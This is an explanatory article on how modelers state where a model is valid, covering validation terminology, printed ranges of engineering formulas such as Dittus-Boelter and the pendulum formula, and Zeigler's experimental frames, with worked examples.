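# Validity frames and domain-of-validity statements in modeling and simulation

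## What it means to say where a model is valid

A domain-of-validity statement specifies which questions about a real system a model can be used to answer, under which conditions, and how accurately. The model can be a formula, a curve fitted to measurements or a computer simulation, and the system may already exist or still be in design. Engineers write these statements because every model leaves something out, and the omissions matter more in some conditions than in others. Simulation theorists, heat-transfer engineers, nuclear safety analysts and chemists all write them, mostly under different names.

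### What "this model is valid" leaves open

The school formulas for a falling ball ignore air resistance, so their errors grow with the height of the drop. They give a landing time of t = √(2h/g) and an impact speed of v = √(2gh), where h is the drop height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a baseball in air, assume that drag grows with the square of speed and that terminal speed is about 42 metres per second. For a drop from 10 metres, the formulas then give a time about 1 percent too short and an impact speed about 3 percent too high. From 60 metres, the time is about 5 percent too short and the speed about 17 percent too high.

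Whether the formula is valid depends on how it is used. It is valid for someone who wants the drop time from 60 metres and can accept an error of 10 percent, but not for someone who wants the impact speed from the same height with the same allowance. It would be valid for the second person if they only dropped baseballs from 10 metres.

A full statement of where a model is valid must specify three things. The first is a property of interest, the measurable quantity or behaviour the user is asking about. The second is a set of conditions, including influencing factors, which are conditions outside the model's control, such as ambient temperature or wind, that can change whether the model is valid. The third is a tolerance, the largest difference between model and system that the user accepts. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) includes a formal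 finding that a simple declaration that a model is "validated" cannot be justified, and that a validation statement should specify the quantities of interest, the accuracy and the domain of applicability.

### The 1979 definition

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues, 1979), a two-page report by a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation, which wanted builders and users of simulations to use terms in the same way. The report defines validation as "substantiation" that a computerized model, within its "domain of applicability", has a "satisfactory range of accuracy" consistent with its "intended application". *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) still defines it in nearly the same words.

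The *domain of applicability* is the set of conditions for which someone has tested the program, compared it with reality "to the extent possible" and judged it suitable for use. The committee included the qualifier because it wanted the terms to work for social and biological systems, where data can be poor. Read strictly, the definition is circular, because validation takes place within the domain of applicability and also determines what belongs in it. In practice, a modeller can break the circle by proposing some conditions, testing the model there and keeping those where it does well enough.

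The *range of accuracy* is the agreement that the tests have demonstrated. The requirement comes only from the word "satisfactory". Sargent wants that requirement set before model development starts, or very early in it. That seems right, because anyone who has already seen the errors can choose a tolerance to fit them. When the output is random, as with waiting times in a queue, tests usually compare means and variances rather than single values.

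Some people leave the accuracy requirement out of the definition. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, the consultant William Oberkampf insists that validation means only assessing a model's accuracy, without judging whether it is good, bad or adequate. This usage is practical because a later user with a tighter tolerance can draw a different conclusion from the same measured errors. The older usage, which includes the requirement, makes clear that someone has to draw a conclusion. A good statement gives both the measured error and the allowed error.

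The *intended application* includes the property of interest, which Schlesinger and colleagues do not list as a separate item. Sargent explains that if a model is to answer several questions, its developers have to determine its validity for each one, and that a model may be valid for one set of experimental conditions and invalid for another. The 1979 report also lists the minimum documentation for a model: its purpose, a description of the model, the domain of applicability and range of accuracy for that purpose, and the tests, with a discussion of whether they were adequate. To certify the model, the user accepts those documents as sufficient evidence for a specific application, so the person who will rely on the results makes the final judgement.

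### Verification and validation

Simulation specialists distinguish verification from validation, although the words are synonyms in everyday speech. Verification means checking how accurately the computation solves the model's equations, and validation means checking how accurately the model represents reality. The National Research Council ties both checks to particular quantities of interest.

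A program that returns 3.50 seconds for a fall of 60 metres has solved the drag-free equation correctly, so it passes verification. A real baseball takes about 3.7 seconds, and only a comparison with real baseballs can reveal the difference. Verification should come before that comparison, because otherwise a numerical error may offset a wrong assumption about the physics and make the output match the measurements. The match will then disappear in conditions where the two errors no longer cancel.

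Measurements have errors too. Gregory Westwater of Emerson Automation Solutions, Oberkampf's partner in the NAFEMS conversation, describes test series in which the simulation agrees with measurements to within 5 percent under eight conditions but is off by 15 percent under one other, until two repeat tests resolve the discrepancy. A bad measurement had looked like a gap in the model's domain. Because of such errors, the National Research Council recommends repeating experiments under identical conditions, even if that means testing fewer conditions, because it is often more useful to have reliable measurements at a few inputs than imprecise ones at many.

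As Sargent points out, a model is invalid for its intended domain if it misses its required accuracy under even one set of conditions there, but success under numerous conditions does not guarantee validity everywhere in that domain. This would be true even with perfect measurements. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, go much further and call the validation of numerical models of natural systems impossible, because natural systems are never closed and model results are never unique. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions match observations is also a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, since a false model might match them too. On their view, observations can only partially confirm a model.

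This objection seems decisive against "validated" as a certificate of truth. It is weaker against a statement about one property, under bounded conditions and within a tolerance, because such a statement claims only agreement, not truth. The objection still applies to conditions that nobody has tested. The National Research Council acknowledges this when it says that there is at most a body of evidence suggesting that a model will agree with reality.

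How much evidence anyone can collect for a model's validity depends on the system being modelled. Oren (1981), in *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies*, quotes the simulation researcher M. S. Elzas, who distinguished three kinds of system. Repeatable systems, such as chemical reactions, allow controlled experiments. Recurrent systems, such as the weather, generally do not allow experiments but can be observed repeatedly. Unique systems, such as the world's climate, have only one history, and Elzas thought that models of them could not be validated. Trust in a model of a unique system has to come from how well its modelling techniques have worked on repeatable and recurrent systems.

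### Three domains that are easy to confuse

The *domain of validity* is the set of conditions under which a model meets its tolerance for a property of interest. It is a fact about the model and the system, and nobody knows its full extent for any interesting model. The *validation domain* is the set of conditions under which someone has compared the model with measurements. The *application domain* is the set of conditions under which someone intends to use the model.

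The validation domain, where a model has been tested, can differ from the domain of validity, where it is accurate enough. Suppose an experimenter measures the impact speed of baseballs dropped from 60 metres and finds that the drag-free formula gives a speed 17 percent too high. That height is now in the validation domain, but for a tolerance of 10 percent it is outside the domain of validity. Tightening the tolerance shrinks the domain of validity but does not change the validation domain. A model may also be accurate enough under conditions where nobody has tested it.

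A fourth region is the set of conditions in which the program runs at all. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this region the "M&S limits" (for models and simulations) and describes it as the broadest bounds within which use of a model produces results. Users can extrapolate beyond the tested region while staying within these limits, so getting a result from a simulation is no evidence that the result is reliable.

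Before using a model, modelers need to compare its validation domain with its application domain. The National Research Council's falling-ball example is detailed enough to show how the two domains can be positioned relative to each other. Its model includes air resistance, and its data come from twelve drops off a 60-metre tower. A bowling ball was dropped from every 10-metre interval between 10 and 60 metres, and a basketball and a baseball were each dropped from 20, 40 and 60 metres.

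- **One inside the other.** Someone wants the drop time of a basketball from 30 metres. The tests surround the intended use. Most routine engineering design is in this position.
- **Overlapping.** Someone wants drop times for a baseball from anywhere between 40 and 100 metres. Tests cover part of the range and stop at 60. Predicting how a new car body will behave in a crash is often like this.
- **Disjoint.** Someone wants the drop time of a softball from 100 metres, and there are no drops of softballs and none from above 60 metres. Safety analysts who model a reactor during a severe failure, or a nuclear waste repository, are frequently here, because they cannot run experiments under closely related conditions.

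### Between the tested points and beyond them

Using a model inside the region spanned by the tested conditions is interpolation, and using it outside that region is extrapolation. The distinction is obvious with one variable, but with several it depends on which variables the analyst thought to include.

On a chart of radius against density, the softball falls inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls, so a prediction for a softball at 40 metres interpolates in radius, density and height. But a softball differs from the other three in surface smoothness, and the model has no variable for that. The National Research Council suggests that a cautious analyst might limit the domain of applicability to the three tested kinds of ball between 10 and 60 metres, and so not rely on the model's stated uncertainty even for a softball at 40 metres. A more liberal analyst might accept any ball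 inside the triangle. Deciding between them takes further experiments or expert judgement about whether smoothness matters, and the Council called quantifying such effects an unsolved problem.

How much of this needs to be resolved depends on the tolerance. The Council notes that if the model only has to predict the softball's 100-metre drop time to within 2 seconds, rough initial ranges for gravity and the drag coefficient might be enough, even without using the drop measurements to narrow them.

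Interpolating between tested conditions is safer than extrapolating beyond them, but it still carries risk. In the NAFEMS conversation, Westwater asks whether tests at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit validate a simulation for everything in between. Oberkampf answers that, strictly, they assess its accuracy only at those points. For conditions in between, engineers run the model again with new inputs rather than drawing a line through the test results. The model's error may be different there because its assumptions hold better under some conditions than others. For example, a flow can turn from laminar to turbulent, or a small deformation can become a large one. Oberkampf suggests fitting a function to the errors at the tested points, using it to estimate the error elsewhere in the region, and widening the safety margin accordingly. This method gives little help further outside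 the tested region. According to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, model-form uncertainty, the error that arises when the model's simplifications stop holding, quickly becomes the dominant unknown there.

### The same idea under other names

Different fields reached these distinctions separately, and their terms do not translate exactly.

| Name | Where it is common | What it covers |
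|---|---|---|
| Domain of applicability | General simulation | For Schlesinger and colleagues, conditions that testers have tried and judged suitable; for the National Research Council, all conditions over which predictions and their stated uncertainties are reliable |
| Domain of validation | NASA | The region enclosing inputs for which the results compare favourably with reference data, so a failed comparison does not count |
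| Validity frame | Simulation theory, systems engineering | The conditions, plus what goes in and what comes out for measurement, together with the evidence and procedures |
| Area of applicability | Nuclear criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions | The range over which analysts may use a calculation's measured bias, its systematic difference from experiment |
| Applicability domain | Statistical models in chemistry | The region close enough to the training data for users to rely on a prediction, often expressed as a distance |
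| Range of a correlation | Heat transfer, fluid flow | The intervals of the input quantities over which a formula fitted to measurements applies |

Anyone who writes such a statement, or decides whether to believe one, has four tasks. The first is to specify exactly what question the model is being used to answer. Simulation theorists do this with an experimental frame, which specifies the conditions of observation, the inputs and what to measure. The second is to find out where the model is good enough to answer that question, usually by experiment. The third is to decide what to do about uses outside that range, which may mean running new tests, arguing for extrapolation with a larger margin, or refusing the use. The fourth is to notice when a model in service is operating outside the range, because the program will usually keep producing numbers.

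## Printed ranges of engineering formulas and physical approximations

The oldest way to state where a model is valid is to print a range next to a formula. A heat-transfer textbook might print "0.7 < Pr < 160, Re > 10,000" beside an equation for flow in a pipe. Most engineers see validity statements in this form long before they run a simulation.

The meaning of a formula's printed range depends on how the formula was obtained. If it comes from dropping a term in a more complete equation, the range marks where that term stays small, and anyone can recalculate it for a different tolerance. The range of a formula fitted to measurements is at best a record of what was measured, and it can't be recalculated this way because there is no dropped term.

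### The pendulum, a derived range

The school formula for the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing there and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string. The force pulling the bob back towards the vertical is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle in radians. The formula comes from replacing sin θ with θ, which is nearly equal to it when the angle is small.

The error in the small-angle pendulum formula comes from dropping the second term of the series sin θ ≈ θ − θ³/6. At angle θ, the true restoring force is weaker than the formula assumes by a fraction of about θ²/6. Over a whole swing of amplitude θ₀, this changes the period about as much as a constant weakening of θ₀²/8. The period varies with the inverse square root of the force, which halves the effect, so the true period is longer than the formula's by a fraction of about θ₀²/16.

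That expression converts any error tolerance into a range of amplitudes. For 1 percent, θ₀²/16 = 0.01 gives a maximum amplitude of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. The limit is 16 degrees for 0.5 percent and 7 degrees for 0.1 percent. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, which compares several approximations for large swings, gives the same two figures.

Printed limits for the small-angle pendulum formula often leave out the error tolerance. *Hitchhiker's Guide to First Year Physics Labs at UCD* (2010) puts the limit at "usually" 10 degrees, where the error in the period is about 0.2 percent. A student who can only time a swing to within 1 percent could use a larger amplitude, but a clockmaker who wants this error to stay below one second a day needs an amplitude under 0.8 degrees.

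Even a derived range is approximate and incomplete. The expression θ₀²/16 gives an error of 15 percent at 90 degrees, but the true period is about 18 percent longer than the formula's. The expression also accounts only for the effect of amplitude. The derivation assumes a weightless string and no friction, so the formula can be inaccurate at any amplitude for a pendulum with a heavy rod.

The formula also doesn't show when it is out of range. As *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) points out, both the exact and the approximate period depend on length and gravity, but only the exact one depends on amplitude. Someone using the approximation never has to enter the amplitude, which determines whether the approximation applies.

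### When a gas counts as continuous

Fluid equations treat a gas as a continuous substance, although it consists of separate molecules. The usual test of this approximation is the Knudsen number, Kn = λ/L, where λ is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, and L is a length typical of the problem, such as the width of a channel. In air at room temperature and pressure, λ is about 68 nanometres.

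| Regime | Knudsen number | Channel width, for air at room conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | Up to 0.001 | Above 68 micrometres | The ordinary fluid equations apply |
| Slip | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.68 to 68 micrometres | Gas slides along the walls, so the equations need a different condition there |
| Transitional | 0.1 to 10 | 6.8 nanometres to 0.68 micrometres | Collisions between molecules and collisions with walls both matter |
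| Free molecular | Above 10 | Below 6.8 nanometres | Molecules mostly hit the walls and rarely each other |

The Knudsen number is a physical ratio, but the boundaries between regimes are round numbers set by convention. They are given without tolerances, and a gas does not change abruptly at 0.001. The widths in the table apply only at room conditions, because the mean free path grows as pressure falls. At a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, even a 1-centimetre pipe has a Knudsen number of about 0.007, which is in the slip regime.

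Users also have to calculate the Knudsen number from the right dimension. For air flowing through a gap 1 millimetre long and 1 micrometre high, the length gives 0.00007 and the height gives 0.07. The height is the right choice because molecules hit the top and bottom walls. A user who chose the length would wrongly conclude that the ordinary equations applied.

Far enough outside the continuum range, those equations are wrong even about the trend. They imply that the normalised flow through a channel keeps falling as the Knudsen number rises, but in experiments it falls to a minimum at a Knudsen number near 1 and then rises again.

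### The Dittus-Boelter correlation, a fitted range

Nobody has derived a simple, exact formula for heat transfer in turbulent pipe flow, so engineers measure it and fit a curve, which they call a correlation. They describe the conditions with dimensionless numbers, which allow them to combine results from different pipes and fluids:

- **Reynolds number**, Re = ρVD/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, V its speed, D the pipe diameter and μ the viscosity. Flow in a pipe is normally smooth, or laminar, below about 2,300 and fully turbulent above about 10,000.
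- **Prandtl number**, Pr = cμ/k, where c is the fluid's specific heat and k its thermal conductivity. It compares how readily momentum and heat spread through the fluid. Air has a value of about 0.7, water is typically between 2 and 10, and some oils exceed 100.
- **Nusselt number**, Nu = hD/k, where h is the heat flow per unit of wall area per degree of temperature difference. This is the property of interest, since h tells an engineer how large a heat exchanger has to be.

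The Dittus-Boelter correlation is Nu = 0.023 × Re^0.8 × Pr^n, with n = 0.4 when the pipe heats the fluid and 0.3 when the pipe cools it. Four sources give different limits for its use. Meyer, Everts and colleagues (2019) list one set in a review of well-known correlations in *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow*. Bell (2016) gives another in *Source code for ht.conv_internal*, part of a free software library. A third set appears in a Brigham Young University course handout, and a fourth appears in *Forced convection configurations*, a reference table from DSPE, a Dutch society for precision engineering.

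| Source | Reynolds number | Prandtl number | Pipe length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 3,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.7 to 120 | None printed |
| Bell | At least 10,000 | 0.6 to 160 | At least 10 diameters |
| BYU | Above 10,000 | 0.7 to 160 | Above 60 diameters |
| DSPE | Above 3,000 | 0.5 to 2,000 | None printed |

The DSPE limits are the ones BYU prints for a different formula, the Gnielinski correlation, so they may be a copying slip.

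None of these limits comes with a tolerance. Jacimovic and colleagues looked for the standard deviations of several well-known pipe correlations and found them in neither the original papers nor the works that cite them. Users have to get the accuracy from later tests. Nuclear Power, an educational website, warns of errors as large as 25 percent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) draft manual for its reactor simulation program TRACE cites a finding that Dittus-Boelter overpredicts by about 7 percent for water and 13.5 to 17 percent for air, at Reynolds numbers between 10,000 and 124,000.

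In their own tests, Meyer and colleagues pumped water, sometimes mixed with carbon nanotubes, through smooth tubes 4 to 19 millimetres wide and collected 1,180 data points. Dittus-Boelter came within 20 percent of the measurement for 76 percent of them, with an average error of 14 percent. About two thirds of the points come from test series that stayed below or barely passed a Reynolds number of 10,000, so that average mostly reflects conditions that Bell and BYU exclude.

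### Water at a Reynolds number of 4,000

Suppose a pipe heats water with a Prandtl number of 6 at a Reynolds number of 4,000. The Dittus-Boelter formula gives a Nusselt number of 0.023 × 4,000^0.8 × 6^0.4, or about 36. Sources differ on whether the formula's valid range includes this case.

The Gnielinski correlation, from 1976, is meant to work at lower Reynolds numbers too:

Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1,000)Pr / [1 + 12.7 √(f/8) (Pr^(2/3) − 1)]

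Here f is the friction factor, which measures the pressure lost to friction. For a smooth pipe, f = (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)^−2. Sources put the lower limit at a Reynolds number of 2,300 or 3,000, so the case is in range. With f = 0.041, the Nusselt number is about 30.

The measurements agree better with 30. Meyer and colleagues fitted a new formula to their data, and it also gives 30 here. It matched 95 percent of their points to within 10 percent. Of those points, 330 come from water at Prandtl numbers between about 6 and 7 and Reynolds numbers between about 2,700 and 10,100. These ranges closely surround this case. An engineer who relied on 36 would expect 19 percent more heat transfer than Gnielinski's formula predicts. If this step limited the whole heat exchanger, the pipe would be about a sixth too short.

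If the pipe cools the water instead, Dittus-Boelter also gives 30 at a Reynolds number of 4,000, but its agreement with Gnielinski is a coincidence. At 10,000, the cooling version of Dittus-Boelter gives only 62, while Gnielinski gives 75. At 4,000, the error from leaving the turbulent range cancels this difference. A good answer outside the printed range is therefore weak evidence that the range is too narrow.

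Software may not check whether inputs fall within a formula's printed range. Bell's function lists the limits in its notes, but the code never checks them and returns 35.9 for the heated pipe without a warning. The notes for a laminar-flow function in the same file give a maximum Reynolds number of 10,000 and a warning of "very false results" outside the limits, but the worked example directly below uses 100,000.

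The NRC handled the problem differently in TRACE. An older program had used Dittus-Boelter, which the NRC's manual describes as unacceptable below a Reynolds number of about 10,000, so TRACE's developers replaced it with Gnielinski for pipes. Gnielinski gives negative values below 1,000, so TRACE uses 1,000 as the minimum Reynolds number in that formula, then takes the largest of the laminar, turbulent and natural-convection results. A negative heat-transfer coefficient is easier to recognize as an error than a plausible value such as 36.

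### The edge is gradual, and it moves

For heated water with a Prandtl number of 6, Dittus-Boelter and Gnielinski agree almost exactly at a Reynolds number of 10,000. Dittus-Boelter is 8 percent higher at 6,000 and 19 percent higher at 4,000. The formula is useless in fully laminar flow. At 2,000 it gives a Nusselt number of about 21, while the theoretical value for steady heating far from the pipe inlet is 4.36. The lower limit for using it, between 2,000 and 10,000, depends on the tolerance, and a tolerance of 10 percent could reasonably allow a limit of 6,000.

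The line also depends on conditions missing from the formula. In water tests at Reynolds numbers from 450 to 10,300, Hallquist (2012) found that the transition from laminar to turbulent flow was smooth and that the point where it began depended on how strongly the pipe was heated. Meyer and colleagues add the shape of the inlet and the distance along the pipe. A single printed number cannot capture all these conditions, which is a good reason to leave a margin near it.

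Formulas may not agree closely even well inside their printed ranges. Meyer and colleagues compared their formula with six older ones at Prandtl numbers of 0.7, 7 and 70. The formulas were generally within 20 percent of each other at Reynolds numbers between 10,000 and 47,000, but differed by up to 60 percent outside that band. Much of the region above 47,000 is inside the printed ranges of all the formulas.

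### Separate limits and untested combinations

A printed range usually gives one interval per variable, and together the intervals describe a rectangle. The measurements behind the formula may cover only part of that rectangle, although readers naturally assume that the formula works everywhere inside it.

An oil with a Prandtl number of 150 at a Reynolds number of 200,000 is within BYU's limits for Dittus-Boelter, but the turbulent-flow data that Meyer and colleagues gathered from a century of experiments include no test of that combination. The test series that reached Prandtl numbers above 100 used oils, and none went past a Reynolds number of about 13,000. The series that went past 200,000 all used thinner fluids, with Prandtl numbers below 20.

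One reason for the gap is that driving a viscous fluid fast enough to reach a high Reynolds number takes very high pressure, so the flow stayed laminar in many of the tests on the most viscous fluids. Some printed limits go beyond the data even for a single variable. Meyer and colleagues list correlations with ranges up to a Reynolds number of 5 million and a Prandtl number of 100,000, but the highest values they could find in turbulent experiments were 401,600 and 276, and they conclude that anything beyond those values is extrapolation.

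With two variables, an engineer can plot the tested points and see which regions are untested. This doesn't work with ten variables, which is a serious problem for surrogate models. A source can help by listing the values tested. For the spaces between fuel rods in a reactor, the NRC's manual reports tests at three ratios of rod spacing to rod diameter: 1.25, 1.38 and 1.50. The program TRACE uses a fixed ratio of 1.33, so a reader can see that it is interpolating between tested values, which a printed range of 1.25 to 1.50 would not show.

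### Conditions that get lost in copying

BYU's entry for Dittus-Boelter also requires a smooth pipe and a small to moderate temperature difference between wall and fluid. Someone copying a formula into a table with columns only for Reynolds and Prandtl numbers can easily drop conditions like these, and some of them matter as much as the Reynolds and Prandtl limits.

Pipe length is one example. Heat transfer is stronger near the inlet, and Gnielinski's correction for this multiplies the result by 1 + (D/L)^(2/3), where L is now the length of the pipe. The correction is 22 percent at Bell's limit of 10 diameters and 6.5 percent at BYU's limit of 60 diameters. The two sources may give different limits because they accept different amounts of error.

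Temperature difference can matter just as much, because a fluid's viscosity near the wall may differ greatly from its viscosity in the middle of the pipe. The Sieder-Tate correlation, a relative of Dittus-Boelter, corrects for this. In Bell's example, the fluid is almost seven times as viscous at the wall, and the correction lowers the Nusselt number from 287 to 220.

The printed limits also differ between sources. *Selected conventional heat transfer correlations from the literature*, a table in the journal *Nanoscale Research Letters*, gives Gnielinski's upper Reynolds number limit as 50,000, while the NRC, Bell and BYU give 5 million. Sieder-Tate's upper Prandtl number limit is 17,600 in Meyer and colleagues' list and 16,700 in BYU's and DSPE's, a difference that looks like two swapped digits.

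The paper usually cited for a formula may not be its source, so a reader looking for the data behind a printed range may need to trace the formula's history first. Williams, in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, finds conclusive evidence that the modern Dittus-Boelter equation came from William McAdams. Bell notes that the usual Sieder-Tate equation is not in the paper people cite for it.

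### A checklist for reading a printed range

1. Find out whether the range comes from a derivation or from measurements. If it comes from a derivation, calculate the neglected term for the intended use and compare it with the tolerance.
2. Look for an error figure. If the range has none, find a later study that tested the formula, and check that its data come from similar conditions.
3. List the conditions that could matter but do not appear in the formula, such as amplitude, roughness, pipe length or heating rate.
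4. Look for measurements close to the intended use in all the variables at once.
5. Compare the limits in at least two sources. If they disagree, go by the data rather than by the wider range.
6. Near an edge, calculate the answer again with a formula that has data there. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance, do not use the first formula without new measurements.
7. When putting the formula into software, program the limits as well, so that an input outside them triggers a warning.

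## How experimental frames state a model's question

In simulation theory, an experimental frame states which of a simulation's outputs its users need and under what conditions. A simulation may produce hundreds of outputs, so users have to write this down before anyone can judge whether the simulation is good enough. A heat-transfer formula needs only a stated range of conditions, because it has one result and its users can see which question it answers.

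According to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1965 definition, an object is a model of something only to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions about that thing. *Modeling the Minsky Triad* (Bonté, Müller and Duboz, 2012) starts from this definition.

### Zeigler's framework

The systems engineer Bernard Zeigler published the framework in *Theory of Modeling and Simulation* (1976) and developed it in later books. The third edition (2019), by Zeigler, Alexandre Muzy and Ernesto Kofman, defines five basic entities, one of which is the *experimental frame*. Of the other four, the *source system* is the real or virtual thing that someone wants to model, and the *behaviour database* holds the data gathered from it. The *model* is a set of instructions, rules or equations for generating data of the same kind. The *simulator* carries out those instructions, and is usually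 a computer but can be a human mind.

Validity, which the book also calls the modeling relation, connects a model, a system and a frame. It holds if no experiment within that frame could distinguish the model from the system. The simulation relation connects a simulator and a model, and it holds if the simulator generates the output that the model's instructions imply. Validation is the attempt to establish the modeling relation, and verification is the attempt to establish the simulation relation.

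In this theory, a model is valid only relative to a frame, so anyone who calls a model valid must name the frame. Verification also depends on the frame. Zeigler points out in *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation* that a numerical approximation can be acceptable in one frame but cause unacceptable error in another.

The experimental frame for a forest fire model depends on the question the model has to answer. Firefighters may want to know whether a team will be safe on a particular ridge for the next several hours. Their frame starts from the current fuel, wind and terrain, and its output is a detailed map of the fire's spread after, say, five hours. Land-use planners may want to know how wide a firebreak has to be to keep the chance of houses catching fire below 0.1 percent. Their frame covers a larger area in less detail, with a range of possible weather, and the output of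 each run can be a yes or no. As *Theory of Modeling and Simulation* explains, a model might rank the planners' options correctly without predicting the spread of any fire very accurately, but the firefighters could not safely use such a model.

### What a frame contains

The formal definition of a frame has seven parts. It includes a time base, the input variables, and the admissible input segments, which are the histories of those variables that the experimenter may feed in. It also includes the observed variables, which the experimenter records. Run-control variables determine whether a run may start, continue and count, and the frame specifies the region in which they must stay. Summary measures turn the observations into an answer.

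An imaginary toll bridge has one booth, open 16 hours a day. Drivers need 10 seconds on average to pay. On weekdays, 144 cars arrive per hour, except for one afternoon hour when 216 arrive, for a total of 2,376 cars a day. The operator first wants to know the mean wait over the whole day, then the mean wait in the worst hour.

| Part of the frame | Day-average frame | Worst-hour frame |
|---|---|---|
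| Time base | One day | One day, divided into hours |
| Input variable | Number of cars in the day | Number of cars in each hour |
| Admissible inputs | Totals from ordinary weekdays | Hourly counts from ordinary weekdays |
| Observed variable | Each driver's wait | Each driver's wait and hour of arrival |
| Run-control variable and its region | Booth status, which must stay "open" | The same |
| Summary measure | Mean over all drivers | Largest of the 16 hourly means |

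For random arrivals and random payment times, a standard formula gives the mean wait as sρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the mean payment time and ρ is the share of time the booth is busy. A simple model of the bridge spreads the cars evenly over the day and applies the formula once. Traffic averages 148.5 cars an hour, so ρ is 0.4125 and the mean wait is 7.0 seconds.

Suppose the real queue follows the same formula hour by hour, which is reasonable because such a short queue settles within minutes. Drivers then wait 6.7 seconds in ordinary hours and 15 seconds in the worst one, and the mean over all drivers is 7.4 seconds. The simple model's estimate of 7.0 seconds is about 5 percent too low for the day, so the model is valid in the day-average frame if the operator accepts an error of 10 percent. The model gives the same estimate for the worst hour, where it is less than half the true value.

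The seven parts don't include a tolerance, but *Theory of Modeling and Simulation* allows a frame to include accuracy requirements. It seems best to add them to any written frame.

### Generator, acceptor and transducer

A frame can also be a working system that the experimenter attaches to the model. In this form, it typically has a generator that feeds inputs to the model, an acceptor that monitors whether the run meets the required conditions, and a transducer that computes the answer from the model's outputs. For the toll bridge, the generator produces arriving cars, the acceptor checks that the booth stays open, and the transducer averages the cars' waiting times.

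The operator can attach the same frame to the real bridge, so that any comparison with the model uses the same definition of waiting time for both. The operator can't control traffic on the real bridge, so the frame relies more on the acceptor there to select the days that qualify.

The acceptor's job includes checking conditions that the model leaves out. For example, the usual 2,376 cars might arrive on a holiday, but with half of them arriving within five hours. The real mean wait would rise to about 12 seconds, but the simple model would still give 7.0 seconds because it has no variable for the time of day. An acceptor that checked only the model's input, the daily total, would pass the holiday as an ordinary weekday, so the acceptor needs the hourly counts from the bridge.

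Programmers can write an acceptor into the model's code as an assertion, a condition that the program tests as it runs. The course notes *Modelling and Simulation Concepts* (Vangheluwe, 2001) do this for a mass sliding on a spring. They suggest a frame in which the mass never moves more than 10 percent of the spring's rest length from its resting position, but the assertion in the sample code sets the limit at 1 percent. The assertion also tests only whether the spring is too long, so a spring squeezed to half its length would pass. Anyone who relies on an automatic check should compare it with the written conditions.

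The meaning of "acceptor" also varies. Zeigler (2026), in *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, applies frames to digital twins, which are models that operators keep updating with data from one particular system in service. In the paper's test set-ups, the acceptor records data such as predator counts and the transducer compares them with reference values, so no component has the explicit task of checking the experimental conditions.

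### Which models can take the question

Before asking whether a model is valid in a frame, its user has to check whether the frame makes sense for it. A model *accommodates* a frame if the experimenter can enforce the frame's conditions in the model. *An Introduction Modeling and Simulation Concepts* (Wainer, 2009) gives the example of heat equations for a classroom, which nobody can use to find the students' average weight.

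The simple bridge model does not accommodate the worst-hour frame, because the frame supplies 16 hourly counts and the model takes one daily total. If an analyst loosened the frame to supply only the total, the model would accommodate it but return the wrong answer, 7.0 seconds. It is better for a model to fail at the accommodation step, before anyone relies on a number.

One frame is *derivable* from a more demanding frame if every model that accommodates the more demanding frame also accommodates the less demanding one. The day-average frame is derivable from the worst-hour frame, because a modeler can add hourly counts to get the daily total and average every driver's wait to get the overall mean. The worst-hour frame is not derivable from the day-average frame, because a daily total does not show how the cars were distributed across the hours. A model that applies the queue formula to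 each hour separately can therefore be used for both questions, and in this example its results are correct for both.

Derivability is useful for searching a library of models. Each model has a *scope frame*, the loosest conditions under which anyone can experiment with it, and it accommodates exactly those frames that are derivable from its scope frame. A librarian could store one scope frame per model and check the frame of each new question against it. A match would show only that the model can produce an answer. A scope frame thus resembles the limits within which, according to NASA's standard, a program produces results at all.

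Zeigler derives one frame from another by selecting some of the variables, adding values together, or replacing numbers with categories. The main example comes from experiments in which plant-eating mites and their predators lived on oranges scattered among rubber balls. The most detailed frame records food, prey and predators in every position. Coarser frames record totals, or only whether each position is empty, occupied by prey or occupied by predators. Zeigler pairs the frames with four models of decreasing detail and describes the most detailed model as suitable only for the most detailed frames. By the definition of derivability, that model should suit the coarser frames too. The pairing makes more sense as advice to use the simplest model that can answer the question.

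### Three levels of validity

*Theory of Modeling and Simulation* distinguishes three levels of agreement between a model and a system, all within a frame. *Replicative validity* means that the model's data match the system's within tolerance for every experiment the frame allows. *Predictive validity* also requires that a user can set the model to the system's present state and predict behaviour not yet observed. *Structural validity* further requires that the model changes state in the same way as the system, step by step and component by component.

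In the book's forest example, records show that the same lightning bolt sometimes starts a major fire and sometimes a small one that dies out. A model with replicative validity generates both kinds of record. To predict which will happen next time, it also needs to represent whether the vegetation is dry. In a wet forest, one bolt may only dry the vegetation, and a second then starts a major fire. A structurally valid model goes through those same states.

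The simple bridge model has at most replicative validity. It has no state, so a user cannot start it with ten cars already waiting. This would matter to someone deciding at 5 p.m. whether to send for a second cashier, but not to someone who wants a daily mean. Structural validity is most valuable to people who want to redesign a system, because changing a component of a model is informative only if that component corresponds to one in the real system.

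Adding detail does not by itself make a model more valid. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002), in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation*, warn that people often assume a detailed model has high fidelity. A very detailed model can still be badly wrong if some of its components work differently from the real ones.

### When a simpler model preserves the answer

Sometimes a modeller can show that leaving out detail makes no difference within a frame. This requires a *homomorphism*, a correspondence between the states of a detailed model and those of a simpler one. If the two models start in corresponding states, they remain in corresponding states after each change and produce the same outputs.

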